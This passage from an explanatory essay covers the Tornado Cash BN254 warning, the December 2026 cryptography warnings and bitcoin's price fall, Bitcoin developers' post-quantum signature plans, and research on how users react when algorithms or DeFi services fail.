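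The advice to stay calm conflicts with depositors' incentives. The ether sits in common pools, so a false withdrawal takes ether from the depositors who remain. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others, as in the run on Anchor. Unlike in that run, her withdrawal does not weaken the pool for the others, because she takes only her own ether and nobody needs to sell anything to pay her.

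About 5,150 ether, less than 2% of the total, left the pools in the first three hours after the warning. At that pace, emptying them would take more than a week, and they will probably never be completely empty. Some depositors have lost their notes, and others may have died or gone to prison. Nobody can move their ether to safety, so it will stay in the pools, where anyone who learns to forge a proof could take it.

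An administrator could have paused Tornado Cash's withdrawals or installed a check that used a different curve. CoinLab notes that some other applications built on BN254 can upgrade through a vote of their token owners. Their users accept the risk of a capture like the one in 2023 so that flaws can be repaired. A compromise is to delay every change by, say, 30 days so that anyone who objects can withdraw first. But that would leave a known weakness open for a month, a long time, and the delay only helps if somebody reads the new code carefully, which the TORN voters evidently did not do.

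In October 2019 the developers found a mistake in an early version that would have let anyone make false withdrawals, so they used the mistake themselves to take out the money and move it to a corrected contract. Somebody who could exploit BN254 might try a similar rescue now, but every depositor would have to trust that person to return hundreds of millions of dollars. The other possibility is a hard fork, but Ethereum's users refused one to Parity's customers and may be even less willing to change the record for a service that North Korean hackers have used.

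After the developers gave up the administrator's key, users no longer had to trust them, but the contracts no longer had a practical means of repair. When the mathematics came into doubt, users became dependent on two researchers, Drake and Sanso, who had no formal authority over the contracts. Bitcoin's users were in a similar position during the inflation bug of 2018, but they had a repair to study and install, while Tornado Cash's users had only a warning. This dependence is trust by the strict definition, because users had to accept that both researchers were competent and honest and that nobody else who knew the secret would use it.

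Withdrawals are weak evidence of how many users trust the researchers. Someone with 100 ether in the pool stood to lose about $145,000. Even if she thought the chance of an attack was only one in a thousand, her expected loss from staying was $145, which may well be more than the fee and trouble of withdrawing. So even a user who thought the researchers were almost certainly wrong would have had good reason to follow their advice.

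## December 2026: weaknesses in cryptography and the fall of bitcoin

Bitcoin's signatures do not use BN254, the curve behind Tornado Cash's proofs, but bitcoin owners had already been alarmed a few days before that warning, when American and British officials announced that researchers had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, without saying which. Bitcoin's price then fell by almost a third in two days, although its software was working normally and nobody had reported a theft.

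### How a signature protects a coin

Bitcoin's curve is the set of points that satisfy *y*² = *x*³ + 7, where all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime number. A simple rule adds any two points to give a third. Ana's public key is *K* = *kG*, the sum of *k* copies of the fixed point *G*. Her wallet computes it by doubling repeatedly (*G*, 2*G*, 4*G*, 8*G* and so on) and adding up the points it needs, which takes about 500 steps at most. Nobody has published a comparably fast way to compute *k* from *K* on an ordinary computer.

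To sign a payment *m*, Ana's wallet picks a new secret number *r* and computes:

*R* = *rG*

*e* = *H*(*R*, *K*, *m*)

*s* = *r* + *ek*

Here *H* is a hash function, and the signature consists of *R* and *s*. Anyone who knows *K* can work out *e* and check that:

*sG* = *R* + *eK*

The two sides match because *sG* is *rG* plus *e* times *kG*. The signature does not reveal *k*, because *s* combines it with *r*, which is also secret. Changing the payment changes *e*, so nobody can attach the signature to a different payment. This is a Schnorr signature, one of two kinds that Bitcoin accepts. The other, ECDSA, relies on the same mathematical problem.

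Someone who could calculate *k* from *K* could sign payments as Ana. Every computer on the network would accept them, because they would be valid under the protocol's rules.

### When the public key becomes visible

An attacker first needs to know the public key. *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on fears that AI will break its cryptography* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) explains that many addresses hide it. A standard address beginning with "bc1q" contains only a digest of the key. When the owner spends from it, the payment has to include the key so that others can check the signature. The key then stays on the public record, exposed for any coins that remain at that address or arrive later. Taproot addresses, a newer type, show the key from the start, as do some of the oldest addresses.

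Even an owner who never reuses an address exposes the public key for a few minutes, between sending a payment and seeing it in a block. A fast enough attacker could calculate the private key in that time and send a rival payment with a higher fee.

Mining uses a hash function called SHA-256, not the curve, and none of the December warnings concerned that function. A thief who could forge signatures could spend other people's coins, but forging them would not help anyone produce blocks faster or rewrite the record of past payments.

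### Two warnings in one day

On Wednesday 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and uses different mathematics from elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the agency said that companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) had told the government about findings that weaken some current cryptography.

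In a second, much calmer statement that day, the NSA and two other agencies said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The two statements had different audiences. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the operators of military systems may have to keep equipment running for decades. Their enemies may be recording messages now to decrypt later. Such operators have good reason to hurry even if an attack on the public is years away.

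Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call for faster change. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, told Newsweek that such a warning was "quite rare" (Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Neither statement named an algorithm, so specialists studied the NSA's technical guidance for clues. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the guidance told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, but still allowed RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. He concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also thought the attack probably worked on ordinary computers, because the agencies had announced no progress in building quantum ones.

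Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's 2025 guidance had already specified the same large curves and RSA keys. He would have expected to see them whether or not anyone had found a new attack. Matishak and Martin add that none of the methods on the list is approved for these networks. This is a good objection to treating the list as proof, but it does not explain the NSA's sudden hurry.

Bitcoin's curve is also 256-bit, so an attack on all curves of that size would affect it, but one that exploited the structure of a particular curve might not.

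### What "broken" could mean

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery the next day. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was new and valid and affected algorithms in use, but he would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security".

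The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken. But according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They may call a method broken once somebody finds an attack much faster than its designers intended, even if no computer could complete the attack.

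The practical danger depends on how much faster the attack is. The table assumes 10²¹ steps a second, as in the estimate for BN254. This overstates an attacker's speed, because it is the rate at which miners make guesses, and a step on a curve takes more work than a guess.

| Steps needed to find one private key | Time on such a machine |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (the best general method published) | 11 billion years |
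| 2¹⁰² | 160 years |
| 2⁹⁰ | 2 weeks |
| 2⁸⁰ | 20 minutes |

A cryptographer could call the curve broken if breaking it took 2¹⁰² steps, but bitcoin owners would still be safe. At 2⁹⁰ steps, an attacker with enormous resources could take coins whose public keys were already visible, but could rarely intercept a payment before it entered a block. At 2⁸⁰, payments in progress would also be at risk. Officials have not said how many steps an attack using the new discovery would take, or whether the discovery applies to Bitcoin's curve.

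### A false rumour and a joint statement

On Friday 4 December Martin Shkreli, an investor convicted of securities fraud, posted that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve anything a quantum computer can, citing unnamed sources. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could recover private keys from public ones. If the claim were true, an ordinary computer could in principle do the same. Dan Roberts, a scientist at OpenAI, replied that the company had "not achieved this result".

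The next day OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI company, confirmed a different discovery in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American post-quantum standards. They had told the government promptly, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

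The companies also said that these weaknesses were unrelated to lattice research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Lattices are the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, reports that outside cryptographers had found the attack in that research even less practical than existing ones, which are themselves impractical.

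The joint statement did not name an algorithm either. Nobody has reported a theft of bitcoin by this method, which is reassuring but not conclusive. If a thief calculated somebody's private key, the owner would see only an ordinary payment and would probably suspect a virus or a careless backup. The thief would also have a reason to steal slowly, to keep the method secret.

### From $59,500 to $41,000

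The table tracks bitcoin's price using figures from VPNLab.io, Tangermann (2026), *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, International Business Times' *The Bitcoin Crash Is Showing No Signs Of Abating* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Expect Hash-Based Signature Drafts by January 2027* (2026).

| Time | Price of one bitcoin | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 3 December, morning | About $59,500 | VPNLab.io |
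| Later that day | Under $51,000 | Tangermann |
| Friday night | Under $42,000 | VPNLab.io |
| Saturday 5 December, lowest price on Coinbase | $40,810 | VPNLab.io |
| Saturday, 13:30 UTC | About $41,600 | VPNLab.io |
| Saturday, 16:53 UTC | About $43,000 | International Business Times |
| Saturday, 18:01 UTC | $44,392 | EconoTimes |

The analytics firm Glassnode estimated that bitcoin owners realised about $4 billion of losses on Thursday, the most it had recorded in a day. Investors also withdrew $715.6 million from American bitcoin funds that day, according to CryptoDesk's *Bitcoin Developers Set a January Deadline After the $4 Billion Capitulation* (2026).

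Analysts calculate a realised loss by comparing a coin's price when it moves with its price the previous time it moved. A loss may mean that the owner lost confidence and sold, or only that the owner moved the coin to an address that hid the public key, and analysts cannot always tell which.

Some of the selling was involuntary. When people bet on cryptocurrencies with borrowed money, exchanges close their positions automatically if the price falls too far. International Business Times UK's *Bitcoin Hits Two-Year Low* (2026) puts these liquidations at more than $2 billion across cryptocurrencies. Such forced sales push the price down further, regardless of what anyone believes about the security of elliptic-curve cryptography.

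Nearly four-fifths of bitcoin's fall in dollars from its October 2025 peak of more than $126,000 came before that Thursday. Higher interest rates and the attraction of AI shares had weighed on the price for months. Bill Miller, an investment manager, told CNBC that the market "was already fragile" and that Thursday's fall was not entirely rational. These conditions help explain why the price fell so far, but the timing leaves little doubt that the warnings set off Thursday's fall.

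The rumour probably added to bitcoin's fall. CFi.CN's *OpenAI量子破解谣言来袭 比特币暴跌量子计算股重挫* (2026) reports that shares in three quantum-computing companies fell by more than 10% on Friday, after rising about 40% earlier in the week. The drop in those shares makes sense if investors believed Shkreli, since nobody would need a quantum computer if an ordinary one could do the same work. Bitcoin kept falling after OpenAI's denial.

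Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, described the price as a prediction market on whether developers would upgrade Bitcoin before quantum computers arrived. Suppose that a bitcoin will be worth *V* if the upgrade comes in time and nothing if it does not, and that investors put the chance of success at *q*. The price is then:

*P* = *qV*

If *V* stayed the same, a fall from $59,500 to $41,600 means *q* fell by three-tenths, for example from 90% to 63%. But this calculation attributes the whole fall to doubts about the upgrade, including the part caused by the forced sales, the rumour and interest rates.

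Ethereum's developers change its rules regularly, so if investors had mainly feared that Bitcoin was too slow to adapt, ether would probably have fallen less than bitcoin. On Saturday afternoon ether was down nearly 16% and bitcoin a little over 15%, which gives no sign that investors favored the cryptocurrency that is easier to change. They may have sold every cryptocurrency, or they may have noticed that Ethereum users tend to keep one address for years and expose its public key with their first payment.

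### The repair that nine developers promised

On the evening of 3 December, nine contributors to Bitcoin's main software announced that post-quantum signatures were now their top priority. They included Pieter Wuille, who had sent the emergency instructions in 2013, and Matt Corallo, who had recognised the inflation bug in 2018. In *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (2026), Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and their six colleagues promised to draft proposals by the end of January 2027 for a new kind of signature, a way for Bitcoin's software to check it, and at least one new type of address. They signed as individuals and said that adoption would depend on Bitcoin's users.

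Their statement does not choose a signature scheme, but EconoTimes expects the drafts to use hash functions. In the simplest scheme of this kind, a wallet prepares to sign a single bit by picking two secret numbers, *a* and *b*, and publishing their digests, *H*(*a*) and *H*(*b*). It then reveals *a* to sign a 0 or *b* to sign a 1. Anyone can check the revealed number against its digest, but a forger would have to recover the other number from its digest. Signing a message's 256-bit digest takes 256 such pairs, which the wallet can use only once. Practical versions link many sets of pairs so that one public key can verify signatures on many messages.

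Bitcoin already depends on a hash function, so hash-based signatures would remove the assumption about elliptic curves without adding one about lattices, in which Anthropic's research had slightly lowered confidence. However, the smallest hash-based signature in the American standard takes up 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a Schnorr signature. Developers may find a more compact design for Bitcoin, but if they do not, far fewer payments would fit in a block, and the old argument over block size could return.

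Other developers still have to review the draft proposals, somebody has to write and test the code, and enough miners and users have to install it. The new addresses can probably be introduced by tightening the existing rules, which would avoid a hard fork. Taproot, a fairly uncontroversial upgrade of this kind, still took nearly four years from its first proposal in January 2018 to its introduction. EconoTimes found no date for activating the new signatures.

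Owners then have to move their coins. EconoTimes' *Nine Bitcoin Core Contributors Make Quantum-Resistant Signatures a Top Priority* (2026) notes that wallets, custodians and exchanges would have to coordinate with developers and holders. Moving the coins from 50 million addresses one by one would fill every block for almost six months at Bitcoin's limit of about 105 million payments a year.

Custodians could make the move easier. An exchange or fund can move thousands of customers' coins in a few payments without the customers having to do anything. People who hold their own keys would have to hear about the change, understand it and act in time.

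### Coins that may never move

Some owners will never move their coins because they have died or lost their keys. Others may not be paying attention. The best-known unspent coins are those that Nakamoto mined in Bitcoin's first years, which researchers usually estimate at about a million. Their public keys are visible.

One option is to leave such coins alone. The first person to break the elliptic curve could then take them, and a thief who sold a million bitcoins could ruin the price for everyone else. The other option is to freeze them. After a deadline, the network's computers would reject elliptic-curve signatures from old addresses, making any coins still there unspendable.

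Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy owns more bitcoin than any other listed company, rejects a freeze, according to *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures* (Prior, 2026). A freeze would break bitcoin's central promise that anyone with the right key can spend a coin without asking permission, and nobody told the early owners that this promise would expire. An owner in prison or a coma could miss any deadline. If developers and users froze one group's coins for a good reason, a government could then ask them to freeze another's.

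Supporters of a freeze can reply that the promise was always that only the owner could spend the coins. If a stranger can calculate the key, the software no longer enforces that promise, and leaving the rules unchanged would let a thief take the coins. A freeze would also be milder than Ethereum's reversal of the DAO theft, because it would not transfer anyone's coins to someone else.

A compromise might let some owners recover frozen coins. Most modern wallets use hash functions to calculate their private keys from a longer secret, usually written down as a list of words. An owner could prove that they know this secret without revealing it, but a thief who had calculated only the private key could not. This would not help Nakamoto, because the earliest wallets picked each key separately.

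The danger from Nakamoto's coins also depends on the cost of an attack. Most of the coins are in batches of 50, each with its own key. At $41,600 a coin, a batch is worth about $2 million, so an attack that cost $10 million per key would lose money. A hostile government might still attack to damage Bitcoin. An exchange's address with an exposed key could also hold far more than 50 coins.

Bitcoin's users can't wait for an owner to complain, as a court would. They have to decide before they know whether the threat is real, and leaving the rules unchanged is also a decision. The choice looks more like the dispute over block size than like fixing a bug, because no technical argument can settle who should bear the loss.

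### How banks would replace the same mathematics

Banks also use elliptic curves and RSA, but their customers' money does not depend on a signature alone. If someone forged a payment order from Ana's account, the bank could stop the payment, correct its records and give her a new card. Nobody can do this for Bitcoin. The bank can also change its software without a vote and require customers to update their app. Whitehouse said people in Britain should not worry about their bank accounts, and that those who used reputable services with automatic updates would "automatically get the uplift".

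An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 requires US federal agencies to protect their most important systems with post-quantum cryptography by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use. Each agency must also put someone in charge of the change, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). The order does not bind private banks, but it shows how an institution can set deadlines and assign the work.

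| Who is changing | Target | What should be complete |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | The move of their own systems |
| British organisations | End of 2030 | Their highest-priority systems |
| US federal agencies | 2030 and 2031 | Key exchange, then signatures, on the most important systems |
| US federal agencies | 2035 | The whole move |
| Bitcoin's developers | End of January 2027 | Draft proposals only |

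Even with a deadline, large organisations face difficulties in changing their cryptography. Sabin notes that some protections are built into equipment that will stay in use for years. Soghoian worries that a rushed change could disable important systems and cost far more than a planned one.

Bitcoin also has an advantage over banks, because its payments are already public and there is nothing to decrypt. Someone who recorded a bank's encrypted messages years ago may be able to read them later, however quickly the bank changes its encryption now. Bitcoin owners lose nothing if they move their coins before anyone can find the keys.

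Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that readiness is now measured by agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly, rather than by faith in any single algorithm. That standard favours banks over Bitcoin, whose supporters value it largely because it is so hard to change, which now makes it difficult to adopt new signatures.

### Expert judgement or tested mathematics

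These events may show that Bitcoin's users were relying on experts all along, since only specialists could tell them whether anyone had found a way to calculate private keys. If the weaknesses "have always existed", those specialists trusted some mathematics that was weaker than they knew, and ordinary users could not have noticed.

The first days of December fit this reading well. The nine developers wrote that they knew of no concrete attacks and had no private information. They were changing their plans because of a government announcement that they could not verify, despite Bitcoin's motto, "Don't Trust, Verify". They had to design a repair without knowing what had gone wrong. Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the people who do know are sworn to secrecy. He also finds that the NSA, which many cryptographers regard as hostile, had been the most useful source of technical information.

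The other reading is that this is how cryptography is supposed to work. Cryptographers invite anyone to attack their schemes, which no bank regulator does with its rules. The joint statement says that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The exchange Coinbase made a similar point on its blog before the NSA's warning, adding that AI could greatly shorten the years of testing that cryptographers need. For many schemes, Hurst explains, mathematicians can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular hard problem. How hard that problem is remains an open question, and he welcomes AI as a way to test it. On this view, researchers found the weaknesses before any known thief did, warned the people who could respond, and did not break the well-tested alternatives.

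But surviving attacks is good evidence that a method is secure only if people would hear about a successful one. Intelligence agencies try to break codes and do not publish what they find. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question nobody outside the agency can answer. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the agency had shut down the AI companies' research on cryptography and wanted a "first look" at future findings. If that continues, the public will have less reason to trust a method because it seems to have survived.

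A long record of surviving attacks is also weaker evidence of security when attackers improve. Elliptic curves had withstood about four decades of work by human mathematicians, and AI models apparently found something new in some widely used cryptography within months. The post-quantum standards have a shorter record, although AI models have now tested them too. Hash functions have been publicly attacked for a long time, which is a good reason to prefer them for Bitcoin's new signatures, but confidence in them rests on the same kind of evidence.

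The two readings are compatible. Repeated public testing is a better reason to rely on mathematics than any single expert's opinion, but nearly everyone learns the results from experts. While those results were public, bitcoin owners could compare what rival experts said and expect someone to expose a mistake. Since 2 December they have had to rely on a few officials and companies, who have told them very little about how serious the weaknesses are.

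## How users react when an algorithm fails

Bitcoin's fall in December 2026 had several causes besides doubts about cryptography. Psychologists can isolate the effect of an algorithm's failure by randomly choosing which participants see it. Their experiments involve forecasts instead of savings, and participants can lose a few dollars at most, but these experiments are still the most direct evidence on whether people keep relying on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

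### Watching a model get it wrong

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In three of them, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using information such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model did both tasks using the same information.

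Four of the studies randomly divided participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 10 or 15 forecasts, another made its own, and both learned the right answers. A third group saw both sets of forecasts, and the last saw neither. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would set their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was an earlier participant.

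People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and nearly twice as large in the airline task. Yet in all four studies, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Among those who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model outperform the human, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a human's larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human.

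Participants in the first study rated their confidence from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot):

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Some loss of confidence was reasonable. In the largest study, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had watched it expected about 15. It got 6 right. Their mistake was to prefer a forecaster who was even less accurate. People who have heard that code on a blockchain always does what its programmers intended may also expect too much at first and be just as disappointed by a first failure.

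Many people stayed with the model after watching it. In the same study, among participants who expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would, 55% of those who had watched it bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

Participants thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested this explanation in seven studies and found that people avoid algorithms that make mistakes because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from them. Telling people that an algorithm can learn made them more willing to use it. The assumption is correct for Tornado Cash's pools, which nobody can change. Bitcoin's software improves after failures, but only because people rewrite it.

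### A small right to adjust

A follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can overrule it a little. The 288 participants learned that a model's predictions of pupils' maths results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who would have had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts.

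The size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. In a later study with 816 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues found that 71% chose the model when they could change its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2, compared with 47% when they could change nothing. In their last study, being able to adjust the forecasts also kept people from losing confidence in the model after it made mistakes.

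Voting on a blockchain service's rules may give users too little control to make them tolerate more of its failures. Participants in the experiments adjusted their own forecasts, whereas a small token holder's vote rarely changes anything. A user who can withdraw at any time has more useful control, though she still cannot correct the program.

### Advice with an algorithm's label

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people trusted algorithms more than other people. Their participants made an estimate, received some advice and could then revise the estimate. The measure of reliance was:

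weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, hears the advice "163" and changes her answer to 156. She has moved 6 of the 13 pounds toward the advice, so she gave it a weight of 46%. In each experiment, everyone received the same advice on a given question, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

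| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm's" advice | Weight on "people's" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| A song's place in the charts | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Whether someone would find a date attractive | 286 | 38% | 26% |

When 119 researchers guessed the outcome of the attraction experiment, they wrongly expected, on average, that people's advice would carry more weight than an algorithm's.

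The two teams' results largely agree once one accounts for whether participants had seen the algorithm perform. Logg and colleagues' participants never learned whether the algorithm was wrong. In the earlier experiments, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were about equally willing to choose the human. People seem willing to rely on an algorithm at first and less willing after they see its errors.

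People are also less likely to choose a model when the alternative is their own judgement. Using the airline task, Logg and colleagues found that 88% of participants preferred the model to another participant, but only 66% preferred it to themselves. This difference cannot fully explain why people avoid a model after seeing it make errors, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found that effect among people choosing between the model and a stranger.

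Expertise also reduced reliance. In another experiment, 70 American national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, while 301 members of the public gave more weight to the algorithm's. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals made worse forecasts than the public. Experts who refuse to rely on code may therefore do so as much from confidence in their own judgement as from knowledge of the code's faults.

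The task can also change the result. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations for books and films to an algorithm's. They also cite a study in which people solving logic problems kept favouring a computer's advice even after it made mistakes.

### Obvious mistakes and newer evidence

How people react to a mistake may depend more on how obvious it is than on whether a person or an algorithm made it. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, a 2026 conference abstract by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, describes four experiments, one of which repeated an influential earlier study. Participants avoided algorithms mainly after mistakes that even a beginner could spot. Equally large errors that were harder to notice put them off less. In two of the experiments, participants avoided another person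 after a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm, which casts doubt on the idea that people hold machines to a stricter standard.

If this carries over to cryptocurrencies, users' reactions will depend on how visible a failure is. Anyone could see that a stablecoin trading at 20 cents had failed. The inflation bug in Bitcoin's software was potentially far more serious, but hardly anyone could have noticed it, and users could carry on as before without the expertise to detect it.

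Reviews that pool many experiments also find that people's attitudes depend on the situation. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, conclude that people favour artificial intelligence when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans, by about half a standard deviation. For many people a routine payment meets both conditions, but a customer whose money has gone missing wants somebody to look at her case.

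In marketing, *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 943 results from 327 studies and found that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments and found that attempts to overcome aversion to algorithms had a modest effect, 0.23 on a scale where researchers usually call 0.2 small. Most of this research concerns advisers and assistants, whose judgement users can weigh against their own. A blockchain instead carries out instructions, usually irreversibly.

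### Trading through two collapses

People used cryptocurrency apps more after the collapses of 2022. In *Crypto shocks and retail losses*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2023) analysed daily figures for more than 200 exchange apps in 95 countries, from August 2015 to mid-December 2022. The number of people using the Binance, Coinbase and FTX apps jumped when TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022 and again when FTX failed in November. Cornelli and colleagues suggest that users were swapping troubled tokens for others, including stablecoins backed by assets. But the figures count anyone who opens an app, including people who are selling everything, just checking their balance or, in the case of FTX's customers, trying to get their money out.

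Large and small holders appeared to react differently. In the days after each collapse, addresses with more than 1,000 bitcoins reduced their holdings, while those with less than one bitcoin and those in between increased theirs. No group's total changed by more than about 2%. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that large investors probably sold to small ones before the steepest price falls.

Another possible explanation is that some large addresses belong to exchanges. Suppose 10,000 worried customers each withdraw half a bitcoin from one exchange to their own wallets. This moves 5,000 bitcoins from a large address to small ones, although nobody has bought or sold anything. The bulletin does not say whether its data leave out exchanges. If the data include them, some of the apparent buying by small investors after FTX failed could be withdrawals by customers who had lost confidence in companies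 and were relying more directly on Bitcoin's protocol.

The bulletin also estimates that most app users in nearly every country had lost money on bitcoin by December 2022. Almost three-quarters had downloaded their app when a bitcoin cost more than $20,000, above its price that December. Cornelli and colleagues calculated that if each person had bought $100 of bitcoin in the month of the download and every month afterwards, the median user would have invested $900 and lost $431, and more than four-fifths would have made a loss.

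Nobody observed these purchases, and some people who download an app buy nothing, buy other tokens, or sell near the top. The estimate also depends heavily on its end date. If the median user had stopped buying in December 2022 and kept her bitcoins, they would have been worth about $1,100 on 5 December 2026, even after that week's crash.

The losses may also have been a weak test of confidence in code. Bitcoin's software worked normally throughout 2022. Bitcoin owners saw the price fall and other people's systems fail, but unlike the laboratory participants, they did not see their own algorithm make a mistake.

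### Deposits after a theft

Thefts from lending services match the experiments more closely. These services are part of decentralised finance (DeFi), which includes lending, trading and other financial services that run on smart contracts. The usual measure of their size is total value locked, the market value of the tokens in their contracts.

Users rarely return to a service that has suffered a very large theft. Fernau's *Most DeFi Protocols Fade After They're Hacked, Analysis Shows* examined the five largest thefts up to spring 2023 and found that total value locked had fallen by at least 96% at all five services. DeFi as a whole had shrunk much less, so falling token prices cannot explain the difference. However, the thieves had removed some of the money, and five extreme cases are weak evidence about smaller thefts. Euler, a lending service, had just recovered almost all of the roughly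 $200 million stolen from it when Fernau wrote about it. Its depositors would be a better test, because they could get their money back and then decide whether to trust the repaired code.

If users blamed code in general for a theft, they should also leave services that thieves had not robbed. *Liquidity Risks in Lending Protocols* (2022) examined Aave, a large lending service, in the week after each of several thefts from other services between 2020 and 2022. Aave's revenue rose, perhaps because users of the affected services moved there. But the number of people holding Aave's own token grew more slowly, so people may have been happy to use the service but less keen to own a stake in it.

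Higher revenue is weak evidence that a lending service gained customers. These services usually raise their interest rates when deposits become scarce, so revenue could also rise because nervous depositors withdrew their money and the remaining borrowers had to pay more.

A theft of about $292 million from Kelp DAO had a very different effect on Aave. Kelp issued a token called rsETH that was supposed to be backed by ether. BeInCrypto's *DeFi TVL Drops on All Top 20 Chains After KelpDAO Exploit* explains that the attackers deceived the single verifier protecting Kelp's bridge, software that moves tokens between blockchains. Aave's contracts had not failed, but Aave was exposed to rsETH. It urged some of its depositors to withdraw, and billions of dollars left. The depositors may still have trusted Aave's code, since they were following Aave's advice and avoiding a share of someone else's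 loss.

Despite its headline, the BeInCrypto report says that two of the twenty largest blockchains gained deposits that month, Tron by 24% and OP Mainnet by 82%. It attributes this to people moving stablecoins to places they considered safer. If that is right, some users responded to a failure of code by moving their money to other code-based systems.

Figures for total value locked exaggerate such movements. Whalesbook's *DeFi Suffers $290M Exploit, TVL Drops $13B, Shows Resilience* points out that the figures count the same assets several times when borrowers redeposit their loans, as many of Anchor's users did. A user who deposits $100, borrows and redeposits $70, then borrows and redeposits another $49 has deposits of $219. If she repays her loans and leaves, a simple count falls by $219, although she takes out only her original $100.

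### Why people buy or leave

Buying after a failure does not require any confidence in what failed. Suppose a token falls from $10 to $2 after a theft. An investor thinks there is a 70% chance that it will become worthless and a 30% chance that it will return to $10. Her expected value is:

0.3 × $10 + 0.7 × $0 = $3

She can reasonably buy at $2 while believing that the service will probably never recover.

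Researchers cannot tell from trading records whether a user is loyal. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, studied 22 attacks between 2020 and 2022. Its *Crypto hacks* reports that the affected tokens lost 14% of their value on average, while trading increased in about 68% of cases. Stefan Kitzler, one of the researchers, says some investors were selling to limit their losses and others were buying in the hope of a profit.

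The data on exchange apps fit a profit motive better than distrust of institutions. New users tended to arrive about two months after prices rose, and Cornelli and colleagues found that bitcoin's price predicted their arrival much better than global uncertainty did. If people joined mainly because they feared banks and governments, uncertainty should have been a stronger predictor, although a global index could miss a crisis in one country.

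Leaving is equally ambiguous as evidence about trust, even if forced sales are excluded. A household that lost its savings in TerraUSD may sell bitcoin to pay the rent, without having learned anything new about Bitcoin's code.

Morin, Moore and Olson found that security breaches at exchanges briefly pushed the stablecoin Tether away from its dollar peg but had no effect on bitcoin's price. The effects shrank over time, which they see as a sign of a maturing market. Traders may also have come to regard such thefts as routine without believing that exchanges are safe.

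### Whom users blame

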